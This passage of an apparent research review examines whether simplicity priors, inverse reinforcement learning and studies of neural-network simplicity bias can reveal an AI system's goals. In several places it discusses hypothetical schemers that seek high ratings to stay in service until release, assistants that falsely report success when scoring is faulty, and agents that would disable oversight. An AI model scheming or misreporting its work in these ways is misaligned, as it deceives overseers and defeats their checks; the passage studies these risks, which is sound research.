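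The theorems hold in both cases, but we can conclude that the prior rejects the intended pair only if we are in the first. Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments that we are.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Limiting the length of the reward alone does not rule out the pair with zero reward, and limiting the length of the planner alone does not rule out the pair with the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally long rules out all three degenerate pairs, but still allows mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

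A penalty on running time looks more promising but may not be enough. The greedy planner has to run the whole policy once per action to find out which action earns 1, but a planner that can read the reward function's code could recognise what the function does and run the policy only once. The indifferent pair takes no longer than the policy itself.

### Is the intended explanation longer than the behaviour?

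Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reasonable explanation of human behaviour is much longer than the degenerate ones. They give three reasons. First, human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to account for every such detail. Second, people's judgements about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, and even with the order of questions, so a particular explanation contains information that the behaviour doesn't. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating preferences from biases and haven't found one.

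The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that none of this shows the intended pair is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the simplest way to generate it might be to run the intended planner on the intended reward. The degenerate pairs would then have to include that program plus something more, as in the second case in the table.

Chaitin's relation between joint and conditional complexity makes the disagreement precise. Since a compatible pair determines the policy,

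K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π) + a bounded error.

If the shortest program for π contains the intended planner and reward as separate parts, the conditional term is the few bits needed to mark where one ends and the other begins. If the program is structured differently, the term could be very large.

Armstrong answered that the intended pair also gives a measure of how far the agent falls short of its own goals in each situation. This measure is a complicated function for a human but constant for each degenerate pair, so the intended pair must be longer than the degenerate ones unless a short program can derive the function from the policy. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute, since the derivation would be short if the intended pair were the simplest source of the behaviour. Armstrong accepted that a short derivation might exist but took the failure to find one as evidence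 against it.

That evidence is weak because people rarely know the shortest program for anything complicated. But Kokotajlo doesn't claim the hypothesis is true either, and expects the simplest account of a human brain to have many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

Kokotajlo also argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning would count equally against using simplicity to find physical laws, which we still trust it to do. We could "explain" the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens. Armstrong replied that physicists mainly want predictions, for which the split between laws and initial conditions doesn't matter. But physicists also ask what would have happened in other circumstances, and the split does matter for that. Kokotajlo pointed out that the law that lists events implies that posting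 nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing.

The analogy is a good reason not to treat the degenerate pairs as decisive, but it is less reassuring about opposite reward functions. We can usually ignore a double negative in a physical theory, but an AI that pursues the wrong one of two opposite reward functions could do great harm, and their complexities differ by only a few bits.

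### What changes when the agent is a neural network

All the pairs in the table give the same actions in every situation, unlike the ratings goal and the user goal, which lead to different actions when the scoring software is faulty. Developers who only want to predict an existing network don't need to know which pair is right. Armstrong makes a similar distinction in *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, where the purpose of attributing preferences to people is to satisfy those preferences, not to predict people better.

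The choice of pair matters when the planner improves and the goal stays the same. If further training removed the assistant's mistakes, an assistant that wants accuracy would report every failure, one that wants inaccuracy would misreport everything, and one that wants nothing might behave as before.

Developers can also examine a network's weights. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to illustrate how this might help. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular tens. She calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the stronger one. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. But if we had the code for her decision, we could check whether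 it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below one half.

This works only if a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability. A network's weights have no such labels, so researchers first have to establish what its internal quantities represent.

Examining a network's internals could rule out some pairs of planner and reward, though perhaps not the ones that seem most absurd. The pair of an indifferent planner and zero reward fits quite well if the network has no component that evaluates outcomes, only habits that happened to earn reward. That pair would be a poor description if researchers found one component that predicts the results of possible actions and another that scores those results and determines the choice.

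The sign of the score would tell us little about what the system aims at, because engineers often write a goal as a loss to minimise, which is equivalent to a reward to maximise. We would normally say that such a system aims at the results it selects, which assumes that it is competent enough to roughly achieve its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observations alone can't justify them. For a network, the training process somewhat supports the assumption of competence, at least on tasks like those in training, because training rewards competence.

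Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness builds this assumption in, because a utility function scores well only if it is much shorter than any policy that does as well by it as the agent's own policy. All three degenerate pairs score badly. If the reward is always 0, every policy does equally well, including very short ones. If the agent always takes its least preferred action, almost any policy does better. And a reward for following π is about as long as π itself, not much shorter.

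Adding competence brings back the problem of simple proxies. *PreDCA*, Kosoy's description of an alignment protocol, gives an example with two possible utility functions for a human. One assigns high utility to putting everyone's brain in a vat and making it feel happy. The other, which is plausibly longer, does not. An ordinary person's behaviour scores about equally well on both, so the protocol assigns the shorter one a higher probability.

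Researchers could understand a network's machinery and still not know its goal. Suppose they find one component that predicts ratings and another that picks the reply with the highest predicted rating. The network would then contain a planner that seeks high ratings, but a schemer might contain the same planner and use it to stay in service until release. To show that ratings are the goal, researchers would need evidence about what controls the planner, such as whether the network stops using it when high ratings no longer serve any other purpose.

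*General agents contain world models* (2025) leaves a similar gap. It proves that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of tasks has a model of its environment encoded in its policy, but it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

### Which rewards behaviour can identify if the planner is known

Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, usually assumes a particular planner. This removes most of the freedom that Armstrong and Mindermann rely on, but leaves open how much ambiguity about the reward remains.

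Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly which reward functions produce the same behaviour for several standard planners. One of these planners is noisily rational, meaning it usually takes the best action, and the worse an action is, the less often it takes it. Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in this planner can differ only in two ways, both of which look harmless.

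Two kinds of change to a reward function leave the ranking of policies the same in the environment where the behaviour took place. The first, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Φ can be any function of the situation, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 1, for example, potential shaping could add a bonus of 5 for picking up a parcel and a penalty of 5 for putting it down. The second moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.

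Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals less because it shows only the best actions. Two reward functions can have the same best actions but rank all other policies differently.

Goals that lead to the same behaviour in training can lead to different behaviour once the environment changes. Suppose that during training, a coding assistant that asks for a review has a 50% chance of getting its bug fixed and a 50% chance of getting full marks from a reviewer who doesn't look. A system that values only the fix and a system that values only the marks both expect 0.5 from asking, so both prefer it to an alternative worth 0.4. After release, every reviewer looks and fixes the bug. Asking is now worth 1 to the first system and 0 to the second, so the second switches to the alternative.

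Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the probabilities of outcomes can leave some of the rewards that fit the original behaviour as far apart in the new environment as the paper's measure of distance allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

A simplicity prior can help a little here. The most extreme cases need rewards that cancel exactly at the training probabilities, and such rewards take many bits to describe if those probabilities are irregular. But "bug fixed" and "full marks" are both short references to concepts the system already has, so the comparison between them again depends on a few bits.

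Recent work finds much the same ambiguity for agents that balance reward against keeping their choices varied. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour then identifies the reward only up to potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed environment, behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards in situations the agent never reaches. So if an assistant has never had a chance to disable oversight, its behaviour doesn't show what it would gain by doing so.

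The behaviour also cannot show that the assumed planner is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is consistent with this planner under some reward. If the planner is wrong, the method still returns a specific reward, but it may not be the agent's.

Errors about the planner can also lead us to infer the wrong goals. Skalse and Abate show that if we assume noisy rationality, we can still rank all policies correctly when we are wrong about the amount of noise, but not when we are wrong about anything else. A schemer during training completely violates this assumption, because its actions reflect what its developers would reward.

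*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if we observe an agent in environments that differ enough in how actions lead to results, the reward we infer will carry over to new environments, even if we still can't identify it completely. This gives developers a reason to vary their tests widely. The result depends on knowing the planner, though, and Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains however many environments we observe.

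Beliefs are another unknown. An inferred reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this problem for an AI whose goal we know and whose beliefs are correct in training. Their example is a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work on average and must then choose between them for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease agree on everything the AI saw in training but recommend different treatments for these patients, and we can't tell from the AI's behaviour which model it has.

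They can still narrow down what the AI would do. The AI's preference for the second treatment over the first must lie between −0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, which isn't enough to rule out either treatment.

If the AI has learned a proxy instead of the intended goal, these limits depend on how closely the two are related. When a result that is good by the intended measure is at least 90% likely to be good by the proxy too, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. With no assumption about the relation, the range covers the whole scale, and Bellot and colleagues conclude that one cannot then infer anything from behaviour in training about what the AI would do in a new setting.

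## The no-free-lunch theorem and the argument from structured data

Any learner, whether or not it has goals, can behave unpredictably in a new setting, because the cases it has seen do not logically determine the rest. The no-free-lunch theorem is the best-known formal statement of this problem in machine learning. One reply to the theorem is that neural networks learn well because real data are simple and networks prefer simple functions. The theorem bears on the universal prior because this reply is also the broadest argument that networks favour low Kolmogorov complexity.

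### Counting the functions that fit

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, studied learners that see the correct outputs for some inputs and then guess the outputs for the others. A learner here is any rule that turns a set of examples into guesses, and its off-training-set error is the share of unseen inputs that it gets wrong. Take any two learners A and B and any set of examples d. If we average uniformly over all the functions that could be the true one, then

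E(error | A, d) = E(error | B, d).

With two possible outputs, both averages are 1/2, for absurd learners as well as sensible ones. Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means holding back some of the examples and picking the method that does best on them. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the method that does worst, and by Wolpert's theorem it beats cross-validation on as many possible functions as it loses on. The theorem applies only if every wrong answer counts as equally wrong. Wolpert found that if the penalty is the squared distance from the right answer, some learners do better on average than others.

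Ebtekar and colleagues prove a simple version of the theorem by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and we have observed the outputs for m of the inputs. The other n − m outputs could be anything, so k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. Now choose an unseen input and any output for it. This fixes one more value, so k^(n−m−1) of those functions give that output, which is 1/k of them whichever output we chose.

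In one example, a function's inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. We observe that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to predict f(0). These observations fit 19^16 functions, or about 288 quintillion. Exactly 19^15 of these functions give f(0) = 0, and the same number give each of the other 18 answers.

Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But another function also fits:

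f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where the arithmetic wraps round to 0 after 18. The product is 0 at all three observed inputs, so f₂ agrees with f₁ there, but f₂(0) = 9.

Learning theory usually recommends choosing from a small class of functions, because a small class is less likely to contain a function that fits by luck. There are 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀, including f₁, and 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, including f₂. The second class looks contrived, but it is the same size as the first, so the advice to choose a small class does not favour either.

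### Priors under which a learner can beat chance

A uniform average over functions is a strange model of the world, because even after a million 1s in a row, the chance that the next symbol is a 1 would still be one half. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results and does not recommend believing it.

A small departure from uniformity can make learning possible. Suppose we give f₁ a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and spread the rest evenly over all the functions. The three observations were certain if f₁ is true, and had a probability of 1/19³, or 1 in 6,859, otherwise. The odds on f₁ therefore go from 999 to 1 against to about 7 to 1 in favour, and the probability that f(0) = 0 becomes about 88%.

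Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, make a similar argument using the universal prior, for functions with two possible outputs. Their learner predicts 1 for the unseen inputs if all the training outputs are 1, and otherwise uses a rule that does no worse than chance. The function that always outputs 1 has a very short program, so it keeps at least a fixed share of the prior weight however many inputs there are. If the number of unseen inputs stays fixed while the total grows, the weight of the other functions that output 1 throughout training shrinks to zero. The learner's average error is then below one half. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage over chance may be tiny.

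They get a more useful guarantee for a learner that always picks the simplest function that fits the training data, though this learner is uncomputable. Let N be the number of possible inputs, θ the fraction of them in the training set, and K the complexity of the true function when the program is given the inputs. If θ is small and the training inputs are a typical random selection, the error rate on unseen inputs is at most about 2K/(θN). For a 1,000-bit function and a million inputs, 100,000 of them in the training set, that is 2%. This figure leaves out some constants, which they put at roughly 100 to 500 bits each on a natural machine.

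Some non-uniform priors don't allow learning. We could be certain that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and still think that the other 16 values are uniformly random. That prior is very far from uniform, but we would learn nothing about f(0) from the three observations. Wolpert also proves a version of the theorem for priors, in which a learner that does better than another under some priors does correspondingly worse under the rest. He describes a learner's performance as depending on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it is given. To explain why networks succeed, we need to say what the problems and the networks have in common.

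### Compressible data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real-world data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks favour such data. Almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random are incompressible, but real datasets can be compressed. They used an ordinary file compressor to reduce a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program that unpacks it. After they randomly shuffled the data, the compressed size was 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the data and not just from a wasteful file format. The probability that uniformly random data would compress as well as the original is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion.

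This shows structure in the inputs. A learner also needs structure in the way that labels depend on inputs, and Goldblum and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own about labels. Suppose a dataset has n inputs, and each has a label drawn uniformly at random from C classes. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × [K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c].

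CE(p), the cross-entropy, is the average penalty for the classifier's predictions. For each label, the penalty is −ln of the probability that p gave to the correct class, so it is 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty. The first term on the right, ln C, is the penalty for giving every class the same probability. The rest of the right side is the most that a classifier can reduce the average penalty below ln C.

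Inside the bracket, K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier, and 2 log₂ K(p) accounts for the extra bits needed to combine that program with other information. The term log₂(1/δ) allows for the small chance that random labels happen to have a pattern, and c is a constant that depends on the reference machine. Multiplying by ln 2 converts bits into the units of cross-entropy, and dividing by n gives the amount per label.

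For a million random labels from two classes, a classifier with a 100,000-bit program, and δ equal to one in a million, the bracket comes to about 100,050 bits if we ignore c. The cross-entropy must then be at least 0.624, compared with 0.693 for guessing. This is about what the classifier could achieve by memorising 100,000 of the labels and guessing the others. A classifier with a program of more than a million bits could memorise all of them, and the theorem would give no useful lower bound on its cross-entropy.

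The proof uses the classifier to compress the labels. Given p, a standard coding method can encode the labels in about n × CE(p) / ln 2 bits, because it gives short codes to labels with high probability under p. Describing p takes about K(p) more bits. The encoded labels and the description of p together specify the labels completely, and random labels almost never have a description much shorter than n log₂ C bits. A short classifier with a low cross-entropy would provide one, so for almost all random labellings no such classifier exists.

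Wolpert's theorem is about predicting unseen cases, while Theorem 3.1 is about cases the classifier has already seen. It shows that a short classifier cannot even fit random labels, so if a short classifier fits a large dataset well, that is strong evidence that the labels are not random.

### Experiments with labels

Goldblum and colleagues looked for short classifiers of this kind in tables of data from a public collection. They first discarded examples until every class in a table was equally common, so that a network couldn't save bits by learning which class was most common. They then trained small networks to predict the labels, adjusting only 250 to 2,000 numbers during training, and rounded and compressed those numbers afterwards. The total description of the labels included the compressed numbers, about 2.5 kilobytes of code, and the extra bits needed to recover the exact labels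 from the network's predictions. For most of the tables, this total was well under the n log₂ C bits needed to list the labels directly.

They repeated the test with convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. The labels for these photographs also compressed greatly.

The experiment is good evidence that real labels have short descriptions, but weaker evidence that networks tend to learn short descriptions, because the researchers forced the descriptions to be short by limiting what training could adjust. Ordinary training can change all of a network's parameters, and the result doesn't have to be compressible.

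A second experiment tested convolutional networks on data they were not designed for. The researchers turned rows of a table into images by making each column a pixel, then trained the networks on tasks that included predicting clicks and flight delays. Convolutional networks work by detecting patterns among neighbouring pixels. They did well on these images even though it meant nothing for two pixels to be neighbours.

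To explain this, the researchers calculated a limit on each network's error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where h is the trained classifier, K(h) is the length of its shortest self-delimiting program and n is the number of training examples. Any compressed version of the classifier gives an upper bound on K(h), so researchers can use the formula in practice. For a classifier that compresses to 5,000 bits, a million examples and 99% confidence, the square root adds about 4 percentage points to the training error. Goldblum and colleagues report that the limits were close to the errors they measured on new data, and conclude that a preference for simplicity almost entirely explains the networks' success.

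K(h) appears in the formula only because the researchers chose the universal prior, so the formula doesn't prove that simpler classifiers are more likely to be right. The same theorem holds for any prior P fixed before anyone sees the data, with ln(1/P(h)) in place of K(h) ln 2. If we gave most of the prior weight to some set of very long programs, those programs would get the tighter guarantee. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) that a theorem very similar to the usual one, read the same way, would justify preferring complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) also discuss whether learning bounds can justify Occam's razor. It is informative that classifiers with short descriptions did fit these tables, because no theorem guaranteed that they would.

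### Experiments with language models

The next experiment used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences from small formulas that combined the number 2 and the position i in the sequence using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They listed all the formulas up to a fixed size and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that generates it. This measure is computable because the formula language has no loops.

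They then measured the probability that several versions of GPT-3 gave to each sequence, using only the first 30 digits for a fair comparison. The probability fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, much as it would under the universal prior. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

GPT-3 had been trained on text, and text written by people probably contains many more simple sequences than complicated ones. The result therefore doesn't show whether the preference for simple sequences was built into the network or learned from its data. To find out, Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-2, an earlier model, with random parameters and no training.

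They used sequences of ten binary symbols and defined complexity as the length of the shortest block that generates the sequence by repetition. A sequence of ten identical symbols has complexity 1, and an alternating sequence has complexity 2. They generated a million sequences, each from a newly randomised network. Simple sequences were exponentially more common than complex ones. The untrained networks also predicted the next symbol better than chance, as long as the sequence was simple.

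A test with longer sequences gives a sense of how large this preference is. The researchers drew 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source and averaged their complexity using the same repetition measure.

| Source of sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2, untrained (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium, trained | 48.41 |
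| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The untrained networks differ from chance by about a third of a unit. With so many samples, the difference is certainly real, but training on text lowers the average by a further 37 to 52 units. So in this test, nearly all of the trained model's preference for repetition came from training. The measure is narrow, since it detects only repetition.

More recent work has tried to train the preference in deliberately. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a 2024 project in which Jordi Grau-Moya and co-authors trained a network to approximate Solomonoff's method of prediction, using the output of random programs instead of real data. The network did well on inputs it had not seen. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data can't fully explain this result, because by the counting argument any finite set of examples, even one drawn from the universal prior,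 is compatible with any behaviour on new inputs. The network must have had some suitable bias before training.

Goldblum and colleagues' experiments measure simplicity by the size of a compressed network, the length of a formula and the length of a repeated block. All three give upper bounds on K, up to a constant. A preference for low values of each is compatible with a general preference for low K, but also with more specific tendencies, such as a tendency to repeat. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that many of the experiments are only proofs of concept. They also note that a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, does a limited amount of computation for each input. This prevents it from carrying out many short algorithms that would generalise well, so transformers can't have a preference for low K that ignores running time.

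### Whether a simplicity bias needs its own justification

Wolpert objects that replies based on algorithmic information theory only assume a particular prior and then show that some learners do better under it. Someone using a learner would have to show that the real distribution of problems suits it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. The uniform distribution is also a very strong assumption, because it amounts to assuming that nobody can learn from experience. Wolpert never justifies it, and without it we can't conclude that all learners are equally good.

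A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that any learner that takes in only data does badly in some situations where another learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with somebody who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any rule for predicting from the previous days will be right every time in exactly one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every time in one. Different rules succeed in different histories, so choosing a rule means favoring some histories over others. This is the rule's inductive bias, and something other than the data must justify it.

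In their view, many standard methods avoid the problem by taking a second input from the user, a model, which is a set of hypotheses to consider. These methods are guaranteed to do well only relative to that model. The bias is then explicit, and the user can defend it for the problem at hand. This is less help with a large network, where the architecture, starting parameters and training method jointly produce a bias that nobody wrote down, so we have to discover it by experiment.

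Ebtekar and colleagues use a second theorem, which they call meta-no-free-lunch, to argue that the success of simple rules on thousands of past datasets does not justify a simplicity bias on the next one. Suppose we face a series of problems, each with its own true function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, and we learn the whole function for each problem before moving to the next. There are 19^19 possible functions, so we can number them and treat the series as a single function from problems to numbers. The counting proof then applies again. However many problems we have solved, each of the 19^19 possible functions for the next problem appears in an equal share of the possible continuations of the series.

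Evolution can't create a bias from nothing either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each computing some function of the same kind. A creature survives each day only if its function returns that day's input unchanged. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the population began as a uniform sample of all functions, only one in 19 survivors will get through a fourth day with a new input. They do better only if the original population contained more creatures with functions like f(x) = x, as it might if simple circuits form more easily than complicated ones.

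Goldblum and colleagues accept that nobody can prove facts about real datasets mathematically. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the experiments, but they ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". A reference machine chosen for the purpose could give f₂ a shorter program than f₁. They propose measuring complexity relative to the information a learner already has.

Sterkenburg doubts that even in Solomonoff's theory, good prediction comes from favoring simplicity. The universal prior predicts well in the long run because it gives some weight to every computable pattern. The usual construction feeds coin tosses to a universal machine, which makes short programs more probable. But feeding suitable universal machines from almost any other computable random source yields exactly the same family of priors, and short programs then need not be more probable. The guarantee of good long-run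 prediction is the same either way, so it does not support Occam's razor in particular.

The sceptical part of this debate is mostly irrelevant to inferring an AI system's goals. For that, we need to find out what networks tend to learn, which is an ordinary empirical question and doesn't require showing that the world is simple. Meta-no-free-lunch counts equally against expecting future networks to behave like current ones, which everybody in the dispute about goals takes for granted. The question of how to measure complexity is more serious. Several measures rank structured labels as simpler than random ones because the difference can be many thousands of bits, but they may rank two goals differently when the gap is only 12 bits.

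### From simple labels to simple goals

Even if real data are simple and networks also favour simple functions, the structure in the data helps rule out arbitrary behaviour but does not distinguish between goals that share all of that structure. In the earlier example, an assistant aims either at high ratings or at doing what users ask, and both goals fit the training record. The labels have the same Kolmogorov complexity whichever goal we use to explain them, so any measurement made on the training data alone, such as how far the labels compress, is the same for both goals.

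The two goals imply different functions once we include inputs outside the training set. A preference for simple functions might favour one of them, but not necessarily the one that comes from the simpler goal. An example from Lattimore and Hutter shows how this can happen. The inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, and the correct output is the first bit. If the training set contains only the eight strings that begin with 0, every training output is 0. The simplest function that fits is probably "always output 0", and a learner that chooses it gets all eight remaining cases wrong. With randomly selected training inputs, the same learner would very likely find the right function.

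Now let the first bit record whether the scoring software is faulty, and let an output of 1 mean that the assistant falsely reports success. An assistant that aims at ratings makes a false report exactly when the software is faulty, while one that aims to do what the user asks never does. If the software worked throughout training, both functions fit the training data, and a preference for simple functions favours the second, "never make a false report". But in the earlier example the ratings goal was 12 bits shorter than the user goal, so a preference for simple goals would favour the ratings goal instead.

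The example is much too small to predict what a real assistant would do, and it leaves out how the assistant computes its outputs. The length of the ratings goal matters only if the assistant applies a planner to a stored goal.

Inferring simple goals from simple data requires the further premise that, among networks that fit the training data equally well, training favours those whose goals have shorter descriptions, given the concepts the network already has. A general bias towards simple functions would support this premise only under three conditions, which Hubinger's argument about schemers also requires: the goal is stored separately, the machinery is equally complex for every candidate goal, and the bias is strong enough for a few dozen bits to matter. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments don't test any of these conditions, because they compare labels and sequences, not goals.

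The claim that real data are simple also has no counterpart for goals. A simplicity bias helps a network predict labels because the rule behind the labels is usually simple. Developers choose the goal they want an assistant to have because it is useful or safe, not because it has a short description. So a network could have exactly the same simplicity bias as real data and still learn an unintended goal, if that goal were simpler and fitted the training record equally well.

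Structure in the data can help identify a goal when the candidates disagree somewhere in training. Suppose that in 1,000 of a million training cases, raters reward a flattering answer over the one the user asked for. A description of the rewarded answers that starts from "do what the user asks" has to list these exceptions, which takes about 11,400 bits if they are scattered at random. If the exceptions follow a pattern that a model of the raters predicts, a description that starts from "obtain high ratings" needs no list. A learner with even a moderate preference for short descriptions would then favour the second description, unless it found a shorter way to describe the exceptions. The raters' mistakes provide the evidence here, and a 12-bit difference between the goals would hardly affect the result. If developers corrected those 1,000 ratings, the two goals would fit equally well, and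 the choice between them would again depend on the prior.

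## Experiments and theorems on which functions neural networks favour

One possible reason for neural networks to favour short programs is that most settings of their parameters give simple functions. Training may then arrive at a simple function just because so many settings produce one. For very small networks, researchers can check whether most settings give simple functions by choosing parameters at random and counting how often each function appears.

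### Functions computed by random networks

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). The network takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two layers of 40 units, and outputs 0 or 1. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so each function of them is a table of 128 bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such tables, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the network can produce almost all of them.

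They drew up to 10 billion random settings of the parameters and recorded the function each one computed. Some functions came up repeatedly, although the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in a billion billion if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one accounted for about 1% of all draws. If the same law holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, probabilities vary by 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the parameters from a different distribution made little difference.

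To find out what the common functions had in common, the researchers measured the Lempel–Ziv complexity of each 128-bit table, which is low if the table repeats itself a lot. All the common functions had low complexity, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell exponentially, as in the bound

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b).

K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, in this case the Lempel–Ziv measure. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function.

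The bound comes from algorithmic information theory. Suppose a function turns up once in every 1,000 random draws of the network's parameters. We can then describe it by describing the network and the sampling method, and using about 10 more bits to pick it out from the other functions they produce. So if the network has a short description, every common function has one too. But a function can have a very short program and still almost never appear, because the argument doesn't guarantee that random parameters will produce it. A separate statistical result shows that a typical draw lies near the bound, but this only means that simple, rare functions seldom turn up in a sample.

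The theory alone gives little support for a network this small, because describing the network could easily take more than the 128 bits it takes to list the whole table. The measured frequencies are the main evidence, but ten billion draws can reveal only probabilities above about 2^(−33), so any statement about less likely functions is an extrapolation.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. They compared the probability of each labelling of the photographs with its critical sample ratio, which estimates how often a small change to an image would change its label. Labellings with a low ratio were much more probable.

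### What happens when the bias is weaker

A network can have a simplicity bias and generalise well for some other reason. To test whether the bias is responsible, researchers need to change it and measure the effect on generalisation, which is difficult with the usual type of unit. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, did this with tanh units instead. In a tanh network, the bias towards simple functions weakens as the random starting weights get more spread out.

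They again used seven binary inputs, with ten layers of 40 units, and drew 100 million random settings of the weights at each spread from 1 to 8. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training inputs, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. When the correct function was simple, networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a spread of 8. When it was very complex, both did badly. The networks with a spread of 1, which were more strongly biased towards simple functions, most often learned a function simpler than the correct one, while those with a spread of 8 usually learned a more complex one.

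The weakly biased networks still had what most people would call a strong preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that their simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their combined probability is proportional to

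2ᴷ × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

When α is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what the researchers measured for a spread of 1. When α is 0.9, a level 100 bits higher is 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as likely in total, even though each function in it is much less likely than each function in the lower level.

The exponent α plays the same role as λ, the penalty per bit in the dispute about whether a 50-bit difference between goals matters. These experiments are the closest we have to a measurement of λ, and they suggest a value near 1, as in the universal prior. But they measure Lempel–Ziv bits in the table of a tiny network's outputs, whereas the dispute concerns the bits needed to refer to a concept inside a very large trained network. The penalty on those bits could be quite different.

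Spreading out the weights pushes a tanh network into a chaotic regime, in which each layer amplifies small differences between inputs. The functions it computes become harder to compress and more sensitive to small changes in the input, and either property could be the reason that the networks generalised badly.

The pattern was similar for larger networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks with more spread-out initial weights or more layers were more likely to start with complex functions, and they made more errors on new images. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which made the correct function more complex, the networks strongly biased towards simple functions lost much of their advantage.

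### Whether trained networks resemble random ones

The frequencies in a random sample describe networks before training. They are relevant to trained networks if training works roughly like drawing random parameters repeatedly until a network fits the data. This hypothesis comes from Mingard and collaborators, and Carlsmith discusses it.

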